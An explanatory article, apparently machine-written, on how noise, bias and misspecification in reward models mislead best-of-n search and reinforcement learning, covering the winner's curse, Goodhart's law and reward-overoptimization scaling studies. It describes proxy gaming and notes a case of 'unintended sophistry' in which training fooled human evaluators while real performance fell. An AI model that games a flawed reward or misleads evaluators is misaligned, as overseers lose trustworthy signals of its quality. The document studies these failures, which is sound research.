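# Searching with an imperfect reward model: how noise, bias and misspecification mislead the search

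## The basic problem: a search sees only the score

Many computer programs solve problems by search. They generate many candidate solutions, score each one, and keep those that score best. Chess programs search over moves, drug designers search over molecules, and a chatbot's language model can write dozens of answers to one question for a second program to choose from. The score is rarely what people want from the search. A chemist wants a molecule that treats a disease, but a trial in patients takes years, so the search ranks molecules by how tightly a computer predicts they will bind to a protein. Predictions contain errors, so overrated candidates can rank as high as good ones, and a harder search finds more of them.

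Hiring has the same structure. A firm wants the applicant who will do the job best over the next several years. That future performance is the *true objective*, and nobody can observe it on the day of the decision. So the firm interviews people and gives each a mark, which is the *proxy* (or surrogate), the score that stands in for the true objective. The source of applicants, such as an advertisement, corresponds to the *base model*, which generates candidates before any selection. A firm that interviews sixteen people and hires the one with the highest mark is doing *best-of-n* selection with n = 16. A firm that hires one applicant at random, without interviews, is making a blind draw.

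In the computer version, a program draws sixteen answers from a language model, scores them with a *reward model* and returns the one with the highest score. A reward model is a proxy trained on data to score answers, often on records of which of two answers a person or another model preferred. If a question has a right answer, the proxy may be a *verifier*, which judges only whether an answer is correct.

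### Four kinds of error

A candidate has a true quality V and a score S. The error is S − V, and its effect on a search depends on where it comes from.

*Noise* is random error that is independent of the candidate's quality and averages zero. An interviewer might score an applicant lower after sleeping badly, or higher because the previous applicant was dreadful. Automated judges are noisy too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small and now old OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to pick the better answer in each of 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own most common verdict, and on one reasoning question 56% did. Some of this disagreement may not be noise, because the study shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and a judge that favours one position would change its verdict for that reason alone.

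*Bias* is error that systematically favours some kinds of candidate. An interviewer who likes confident talkers, for example, will consistently overmark them. In Yagubyan's data, GPT-4o-mini leaned towards whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 questions; GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which chance could easily produce. Bias matters to a search only if it differs between candidates. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade student essays and found a gap of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale between the harshest and the mildest. Even that gap would not change a best-of-n choice if the harsh grader were equally harsh to every essay. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, makes the same observation about leaderboards, where a bias that lifts every entry equally cannot change the winner.

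*Misspecification* is bias that arises because the proxy measures the wrong thing or cannot represent the right one. For example, an interview for a bookkeeping job mostly measures conversational skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer was better. Such a model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping, so a search against it returns very long answers even when short ones would be better.

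*Truncation bias* arises from scoring before the outcome is known. Suppose the firm replaces the interview with a trial week. It now observes real work, which is the right thing to observe, but people who learn slowly and end up better than their colleagues look poor in week one. Measuring that week more carefully would not correct this. The same bias routinely affects programs that score half-written answers or unfinished games.

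### What averaging removes

The obvious remedy for an unreliable score is to take it several times. Split the error of the j-th scoring of a candidate into a part B that recurs and a noise term E_j that is fresh each time. The average of k scorings is

V + B + (E₁ + … + E_k)/k.

If each noise term has standard deviation s, the average of k of them has standard deviation s/√k, so averaging sixteen scores cuts the noise to a quarter. Averaging does not change B, so it cannot reduce misspecification or truncation bias, which are both part of B.

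The grading studies support this. Sunkavalli's models scored every essay at least three times. One or two calls were enough to produce marks that a repeat would largely reproduce, but on three of the four English essay sets those marks were still less accurate than a second trained human's. Calibrating against 30 to 100 essays that humans had already marked removed most of the error that calibration can remove. This corrected the uniform harshness, which has no effect on which candidate best-of-n picks. The disagreements about particular essays remained, and those can lead best-of-n to pick the wrong one. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) reports a similar result for music-analysis answers, where one prompting method gave nearly the same marks on every run but agreed with teachers less well than a rival method.

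A related trick is to smooth the proxy's score by averaging it over small random changes to the candidate. *Flat-Consensus Diffusion for Robust Data Reshaping under Noisy Evaluator* (2026) reports that smoothing helped a search when the proxy had learned from noisy labels or from half the usual number of labels, but that the smoothed score kept whatever bias the proxy had. Noise and bias also differ in this way when scores are used to train a system instead of to choose among its outputs. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove for one standard training method that zero-mean noise in the reward leaves the direction of learning correct on average. If a systematic bias shifts that direction, averaging over more trial runs does not remove the shift.

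A panel of different judges does better than one judge asked repeatedly only to the extent that the judges' biases differ. If the biases of any two judges have correlation ρ, then the average bias of k judges has a variance equal to ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of one judge. In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges with ρ = 0.9 reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent judges would, although their noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's. Arbuzov has not estimated ρ for any real panel, so the example doesn't show how common this is. Agreement among the judges doesn't rule out a shared bias, because a shared bias can also make them agree. Detecting it requires cases whose true quality is known from another source.

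### Gaussian noise and the winner's curse

Noise alone has two effects on a best-of-n search, and a short calculation keeps them apart. Let quality V follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is S = V + E, where E is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Scores then have variance 1 + s². Write m_n for the expected value of the highest of n standard normal draws; for n = 16 it is about 1.77. The winner's expected score is therefore

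m_n × √(1 + s²).

Only part of this is quality. Among candidates with a given score S, the average quality is S/(1 + s²), because quality and noise contribute to a high score in proportion to their variances. (Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for reward models.) Dividing the winner's expected score by 1 + s² gives its expected quality:

m_n / √(1 + s²).

| Noise s | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Overstatement |
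|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 5.03 |

With s = 1, the winner scores about 2.50 and is worth 1.25. With s = 3, it scores about 5.6 but is worth only 0.56. A search using a perfectly accurate score would get 0.56 from just two candidates, so at that noise level fourteen of the sixteen draws are in effect wasted.

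The last column is the *winner's curse*: the selected candidate's score overstates its quality because selection favours candidates whose errors raise their scores. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder for an item of uncertain worth tends to be whoever overestimated it most. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect for anyone who chooses among options by their estimated value, and called it the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints their simplest case, in which all the options are equally good. The best-looking of three options then falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce this shortfall, though less than the original paper said. For three options spaced one standard deviation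 apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

The curse does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. Call the winner w and the truly best candidate b. Then

S_w − V_w ≥ S_w − V_b ≥ S_b − V_b.

The left inequality holds because w cannot be better than b, and the right one because b did not outscore w. If the scores are unbiased, the final term averages zero, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three definitions of the curse: the gap between the winner's estimated and true values, which is the gap in the table; the gap between the winner's estimate and the value of the truly best option; and a version that starts from a control.

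Measurements fit the simple model fairly well. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the other candidates held up on other questions. The Gaussian formula predicted the surviving share with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and several test sizes. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law for choosing among Gaussian draws using noisy comparisons, and found that it accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in results from real reward models.

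### Why independent noise cannot make guidance worse than none

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that an optimizer can overestimate what its decisions will yield without making bad decisions. In the table, the winner's quality shrinks as the noise grows, but it stays above 0, the average quality of a blind draw. More generally, even without Gaussian distributions, best-of-n is never worse on average than a single blind draw if the candidates come independently from one base model and each score carries independent noise from the same distribution.

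This is because a candidate wins when the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, and the chance of that cannot fall as its own score rises. With its noise held fixed, raising its quality raises its score by the same amount, so its chance of winning cannot fall. This is true for every value of the noise, and the noise has the same distribution whatever the quality, so it stays true after averaging over the noise. The averaged chance that a candidate of quality V wins, q(V), therefore never decreases in V.

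By symmetry each candidate wins with overall probability 1/n, so the average of q(V) is 1/n. The winner's expected quality is n × E[V q(V)]. A blind draw has expected quality E[V], which equals n × E[V] × E[q(V)]. Subtracting one from the other leaves

n × Cov(V, q(V)).

This covariance cannot be negative. For any two qualities V and V′, the higher quality never has the lower chance, so the product (V − V′)(q(V) − q(V′)) is zero or positive. The average of this product over independent pairs is twice the covariance. The winner is therefore worth at least as much, on average, as the blind draw.

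The theorem only compares n candidates with one, so it doesn't imply that 64 candidates beat 16. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that quality and score can even be negatively related among the top scores when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian. The theorem also doesn't imply that noise does little harm. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), adding heavy Gaussian noise to a reward model's scores reduced the accuracy of a guided search by 16.9% relative to the noise-free run.

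The theorem does establish that a search can do worse than a blind draw only if the error depends on the candidate. When quality and score are jointly Gaussian, the winner's expected quality is m_n times the correlation between the two, so the search does harm only if the bias runs against quality strongly enough to make that correlation negative. Outside the Gaussian case, even error with mean zero can do harm. Suppose half the candidates are worth +1 and are scored exactly right, while the other half are worth −1 and their scores carry Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A blind draw is worth 0 on average. The best of sixteen by score is one of the bad candidates about 88% of the time and is worth −0.77 on average, because at least one of the eight or so erratic scores usually lands above +1. Repeated scoring would fix this case, but it would not fix a bias. Arbuzov lists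 a milder, related effect in league tables, where the smallest units fill both the top and the bottom because their averages vary most.

Small errors in the score can do only limited damage. In a comment on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth points out that if the score is within ε of the true value for every candidate, the candidate with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Serious failures therefore happen where the score stops resembling the goal at all. Wentworth's example is a bounty on dead snakes, where the number of dead snakes works as a measure of pest control until people start farming snakes.

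People usually discuss such failures under the heading of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds:

- Regressional: selecting on the proxy also selects on the noise in it. Their simplest model is goal plus normal noise, as in the worked example.
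- Extremal: selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not move the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It describes this kind as the easiest of the four to beat, because a statistician can discount a high score for the noise it probably contains. Best-of-n only selects among finished candidates, so its errors are mostly regressional and extremal. Gaussian regressional error would let true reward keep rising with the proxy, but Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall, so they attributed most of the fall to extremal error.

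### Worse than what?

Whether guidance hurts also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the base model gets a maths question right 40% of the time, and a program draws sixteen answers to it.

*One blind draw* is right 40% of the time. A search can beat this baseline only if its score contains some information, and a search that does worse would improve by ignoring the score. Aouad and colleagues call this baseline a reward-blind policy and measure their gains against it.

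*Whether any sample is correct* gives the ceiling on accuracy. At least one of the sixteen answers is right with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁶, or 99.97%, and no method of choosing among them can exceed that. Selection errors cause any gap between this ceiling and the actual result. A better reward model would not raise a low ceiling, which is due to the base model.

*Majority vote* returns the most frequent final answer and needs no reward model. Its accuracy depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The vote is right more than 95% of the time if the wrong answers are spread evenly over thirty different values, but only about 21% of the time if they are all the same, with ties settled by a coin flip. In the second case, picking a candidate at random is more accurate. Majority vote doesn't work for essays or molecules, because no two candidates are alike.

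*Best-of-n with equal compute* is the baseline for more elaborate searches, which score unfinished work or run for several rounds and may call the base model and the reward model hundreds of times. The baseline uses the same compute to generate finished answers and the same reward model to choose among them. If the elaborate search does worse, the reward model may still be usable, and the problem may be how the search applied it.

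A reward model that finds a right answer in 70% of such cases beats a random pick by 30 percentage points. But it still passes over a correct answer among the candidates nearly three times in ten, and it does worse than a majority vote, which needs no reward model, whenever the wrong answers differ from one another.

Loops that improve an existing design must also be compared with leaving the design alone, and by that comparison pure noise can do harm. Hu and Tang work through a proposed change that makes the design worse by an amount e, tested with Gaussian noise of standard deviation e. A loop that accepts any measured gain will accept this change about one time in six. When it does, the measured gain averages 0.53e, but the true result is a loss of e. This is consistent with the theorem, because a blind draw from such proposals would lose e every time. The example is realistic, since in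 Hu and Tang's runs, after the first round of rewriting, only 4% to 39% of the proposed instructions were better than the ones they would have replaced.

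## Choosing answers by a learned preference model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model gives each answer a number r. Under the standard formulation, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

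An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score new answers far more cheaply than people can. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the base model step by step so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, while best-of-n leaves the base model unchanged.

Either method can optimize the preference model's score too far. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured when this happens. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old, but later studies still use their set-up and test their curves.

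### A large model in place of people

Finding the point where a search starts doing harm requires knowing the true quality of the selected answers at every stage, and human judgements are too expensive to collect on that scale. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and defined its score as the true objective. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised the answers of a base model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

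One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of a hundred, the proxy scored a muddled sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, but averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls as the number of answers increases.

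### Measuring how hard a search selects

In best-of-n, n shows how hard the search selects, but reinforcement learning has no n. Gao and colleagues therefore plotted both methods against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a search has moved the distribution of answers from the base model's. To compute it, one divides each answer's probability under the search by its probability under the base model, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answers the search returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* shows that if a search keeps drawing from the base model until an answer falls in a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. A search that accepts only the top 1% of answers has therefore moved log 100, or 4.6 nats.

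For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's answers that score below it. The base model's answers have ranks spread evenly over that interval. The highest of n such ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u by that factor. The average logarithm of the factor over the selected answers is log n + (n − 1) × E[log u], where E[log u] equals −1/n. With n = 16 the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. A thousand samples give 5.9 nats, and 60,000 give only 10.0.

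The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. In its counterexample, the base model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The error is negligible for long answers, which almost never repeat word for word, but it can matter for prompts with one-word answers.

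### The rise and the fall

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gold score, measured from the base model's average. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit their averages well:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and can differ between proxies. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the search to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

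The first term matches the Gaussian case worked out earlier. For large n, the expected maximum of n normal draws is close to √2 times d, so a proxy whose only fault was Gaussian noise would give a nearly straight line in d, and more noise would lower its slope. The term with b bends the line downwards.

Setting the slope of the best-of-n curve to zero gives a − 2b·d = 0, so the peak lies at

d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b).

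The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), though one of the paper's captions gives this value as the maximum score. The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's d and four times its KL divergence. The published fits appear only as plots, so the table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25, to show the curve's shape.

| Samples n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
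| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, 16 samples give 90% of the best attainable gain, and the gain peaks at 147 samples. It then declines slowly. At 60,000 samples the search still does much better than a blind draw, and the gain would fall to zero only at about 24 million. If b were half as large, the peak would be at about 24 million samples, and no practical best-of-n search would reach the decline. An experiment that finds no harm after a few hundred samples may therefore have stopped before the peak.

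For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1), with height b·exp(a/b − 1).

The gain returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

The two curves are not comparable at the same d, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to pass it. In reinforcement learning the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with log n. Some changes to a model also increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a somewhat higher gold score. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for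 the other.

### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies made the search safer. For both methods, b fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's number of parameters. For best-of-n, a also changed smoothly, while for reinforcement learning a single value of a fitted every proxy size. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

More labelled comparisons also helped, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, which gives a loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) of 0.693. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684 and did not change the gold score after optimisation, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave clearly better gold scores. Above about 2,000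 comparisons, larger proxies generally gained more from extra data. They did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past that point, though the researchers noted that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

Using a larger base model had little effect on over-optimisation. When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter base model with a 6-billion-parameter one, its answers started from a higher gold score and gained less from the search. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that over-optimisation depended mainly on the proxy, though the evidence is thin because the researchers tested only two sizes.

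### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues reported that a and b changed with the amount of data, but found no clean law for how. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues supplied one for the best gain that a search can reach. With M comparisons to learn from and a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain grows as

√(min{log M, K}).

Their theoretical model is a game of picking from Gaussian draws. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. Somebody has compared M pairs of answers, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The search sees the results of the comparisons and picks one suitable answer. Its expected gain over a blind choice is then at most

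σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain. First, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average. At best, then, the search picks the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2 log N). Second, a blind choice has a Gaussian reward, and shifting the whole distribution raises its mean by Δ with the least KL divergence, Δ²/(2σ²) nats. A divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).

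One method nearly reaches the ceiling. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the answers. For each prompt, it draws up to e^K of the suitable answers and returns the highest-ranked. Because log √M is half of log M, the method falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2 when both budgets are large.

Noisy labels do not change the ceiling, but the noisier they are, the more data it takes to get close to it. If each comparison follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the construction ranks answers by the share of their comparisons they win. Each answer takes part in many comparisons, so the random errors average out and the loss from misranking shrinks towards zero as M grows.

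To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward model and Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers, tried best-of-n at many values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

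These peaks closely followed a straight line in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, the line accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M reached 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the line in √(log M). The results favoured the square root only for the larger proxies, with noiseless labels. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M, so the experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the square root. The true rewards also weren't quite Gaussian. For all four prompts that the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

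In the noisy version, noise flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, and the fit still accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation. The slow growth makes it hard to fix a proxy with data alone. Doubling √(log M) means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to 130 billion.

The law limits how much a search can gain, but it does not predict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. As K increases, this limit rises and then levels off. It never falls, because a search with a large KL budget can leave most of it unused. The experiments do not test the decline either, since they fit only the highest point of each curve.

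The proof also uses an unusually well-behaved proxy, which scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. An answer that nobody has compared with anything gets the average. For such a proxy the winner's score is correct on average, so there is no winner's curse, and picking the highest-scoring answer cannot lower the expected true reward. A neural network trained on the same comparisons extrapolates instead, and can give a strange answer a very high score that no comparison supports. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing K in step with log(pM) and warn that a faster increase risks over-optimisation. Their theorem shows that extra divergence eventually brings no benefit, but the warning about harm rests on measurements of real proxies. The theorem also does not give a number for K, because p is a stylised quantity that the experiments did not measure.

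*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares a model optimised for the gold reward with one optimised for a proxy, both with a penalty of λ per nat of KL divergence, and finds that the effect of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as λ falls. This happens because the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and then rescales. An answer that the proxy overrates by one point therefore gets e^(1/λ) times too much weight relative to a correctly scored one. That factor is 2.7 when λ = 1 and 148 when λ = 0.2. Other ways to restrain a search include ensembles of reward models.

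### Does accuracy on a test set predict the damage?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning the share of pairs that it ranks as people did. If Gaussian noise were the only error, this number would be enough. With noise of standard deviation s, and true quality of standard deviation 1, accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(1/s)/π.

A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly then has s = 1, and the true value of the answers it picks is on average half their score. At s = 2 the model ranks only 65% of pairs correctly, but searching harder still never makes the chosen answer worse on average.

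A reward model might rank almost everything perfectly but give its highest scores to a kind of junk that makes up 1% of the base model's answers. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one junk answer, so its accuracy is 98%. Yet best-of-16 returns junk 15% of the time, best-of-100 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always does. Under heavy selection, this model is far more dangerous than the 65% one, because a test on random pairs rarely includes the answers that a hard search finds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that optimisation changes the distribution of answers, so a reward model that predicted well before optimisation may not do so afterwards.

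Real reward models fall somewhere between these two examples. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with the share of the possible gain that remained when a search used the proxy instead of the gold model. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy behaved very differently. With one gold model, stronger optimization lowered the gold score for hardly any of the proxies, while with another it did so for almost all of them. Testing the proxies on five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly.

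Accuracy is a better guide when selection is light. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 1,865 prompts on which a reward model mostly has to find the one good answer among four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven other benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. But best-of-16 amounts to less than two nats, a range in which selecting harder usually still improves true quality, even with a flawed proxy. The correlation is therefore a good reason to use the test when choosing a reward model for best-of-16, but it is little evidence of how well a model would work for best-of-10,000.

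The same test predicted results poorly for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained one base model against 17 of the reward models. Reward models with test scores from about 50 to 68 led to similar results if they came from the same family as the base model and had been trained on similar prompts. Some of the top scorers came from a different starting model, and training against them often brought no improvement.

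In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in the true objective. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the true objective. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Their explanation is that some errors do no harm in training and others help. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of an answer when its score is above the model's current average, and raises it faster for answers that the model already gives often. Errors on very rare answers therefore hardly matter, at least for a limited time. It also usually doesn't matter how low the proxy scores an answer that is already below average. An error can even help when it gives a common, mediocre answer too low a score. In one of their simulations, the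 best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre answer had 0.8, and all others had −1. When the best answer was much rarer than the mediocre one, a model trained on the true rewards came to favour the mediocre answer and made little further progress for a long time. With a proxy that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the model learned the best answer without that delay.

Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are unlikely to do harm. This usually improved the predictions, but the correlations still stayed below 0.4. Best-of-n doesn't stall this way, because it learns nothing from one draw to the next. If all other scores are right, underrating a mediocre answer can only make best-of-n's choices worse. This is probably one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n better than it predicts reinforcement learning.

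Gao and colleagues had hoped for a simpler rule, that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data. They described their results at n = 1,000 as weak support for this rule. But all their proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they probably made similar kinds of errors. The later studies suggest that the rule fails when reward models differ in more than size and data.

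### The gold model is not a person

Every study with a gold model is open to the objection that it measures agreement between two machines, which may share blind spots. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident nonsense, a search that produces more of it will look successful, and the measured decline will be too small or come too late. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to the real world. This is a serious worry because their gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 models. The riddle shows how far a gold model's scores can be from a human reader's judgment. At n = 30,000, the answer the proxy scored highest was a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above "A sponge".

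Using a gold model much larger than the proxies addresses part of the objection. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual reason for this choice: human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully, and small proxies likewise can't fully capture a large gold model. The models can still share errors learned from similar training text. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different families, which should help somewhat, but they too leave a test with human preferences to future work.

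A machine judge can also hide over-optimisation by being too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared training on human preferences with training on simulated ones. Over-optimisation appeared with human labels but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, even though that judge agreed with people more often than the noisier simulation did. Over-optimisation reappeared when the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and added random noise to their choices. Tests with only the single-prompt judge would have made it seem safe to optimise for much longer than it was. Consistent labels do not always hide the problem, since Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with a gold model that labelled without noise.

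The best evidence that the decline is real comes from an experiment with human judges that predates the gold-model method. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and then optimised against it to different degrees. People liked the summaries better after light optimisation, but with more, their ratings fell while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The rise and fall are therefore not an artefact of machine judges, but the particular values of a and b, and the n at which the peak comes, may well be. They would need to be measured again for human preferences.

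Human judgement is also a proxy. In the same project, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. The team had trained its labellers closely because labellers in earlier work had approved summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a 2024 experiment on "unintended sophistry" in which training on human preferences raised performance as judged by human evaluators by 9.4 points but lowered an oracle score of actual performance by 1.8 points. A gold model that copied these evaluators perfectly would have scored this change as an improvement.

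## Limiting how hard selection pushes on a reward model

Suppose a program has 100 finished answers to a question, scored by a reward model that its developers know to be flawed. It could return the top-scoring answer, or ignore the scores and pick an answer at random. Researchers have proposed many rules between these extremes, and each limits how far the scores can shift the choice away from a random one. We can test these rules on the earlier example, in which a reward model gives its highest scores to the 1% of the base model's answers that are junk.

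### Stopping at a smaller n

The simplest way to limit selection is to draw fewer answers. If a single sampled answer has expected harm h, the answer best-of-n selects has expected harm at most n × h, because it cannot do more harm than all n answers combined. This limit holds for any reward model, however bad.

To choose n well, a developer needs to know how true quality changes as n grows. The expected true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point if true quality rises with proxy rank up to some point and falls after it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state this result as a theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that answers in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking are wrong, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are right, those above that are wrong again, and the top 0.01%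 are right. One draw is then right 49% of the time, best-of-8 92%, best-of-1,000 about 10% and best-of-100,000 almost always, so there are two turning points.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. Let u again be an answer's rank under the proxy, and r(u) the average true reward at that rank. The expected true reward of best-of-n is the integral of r(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its slope in n is

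∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du.

HedgeTune estimates this integral from answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, and finds the n that makes the integral zero. The true scores might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use routinely. A zero slope can also mark a minimum, so a developer should check the true reward on either side of that n.

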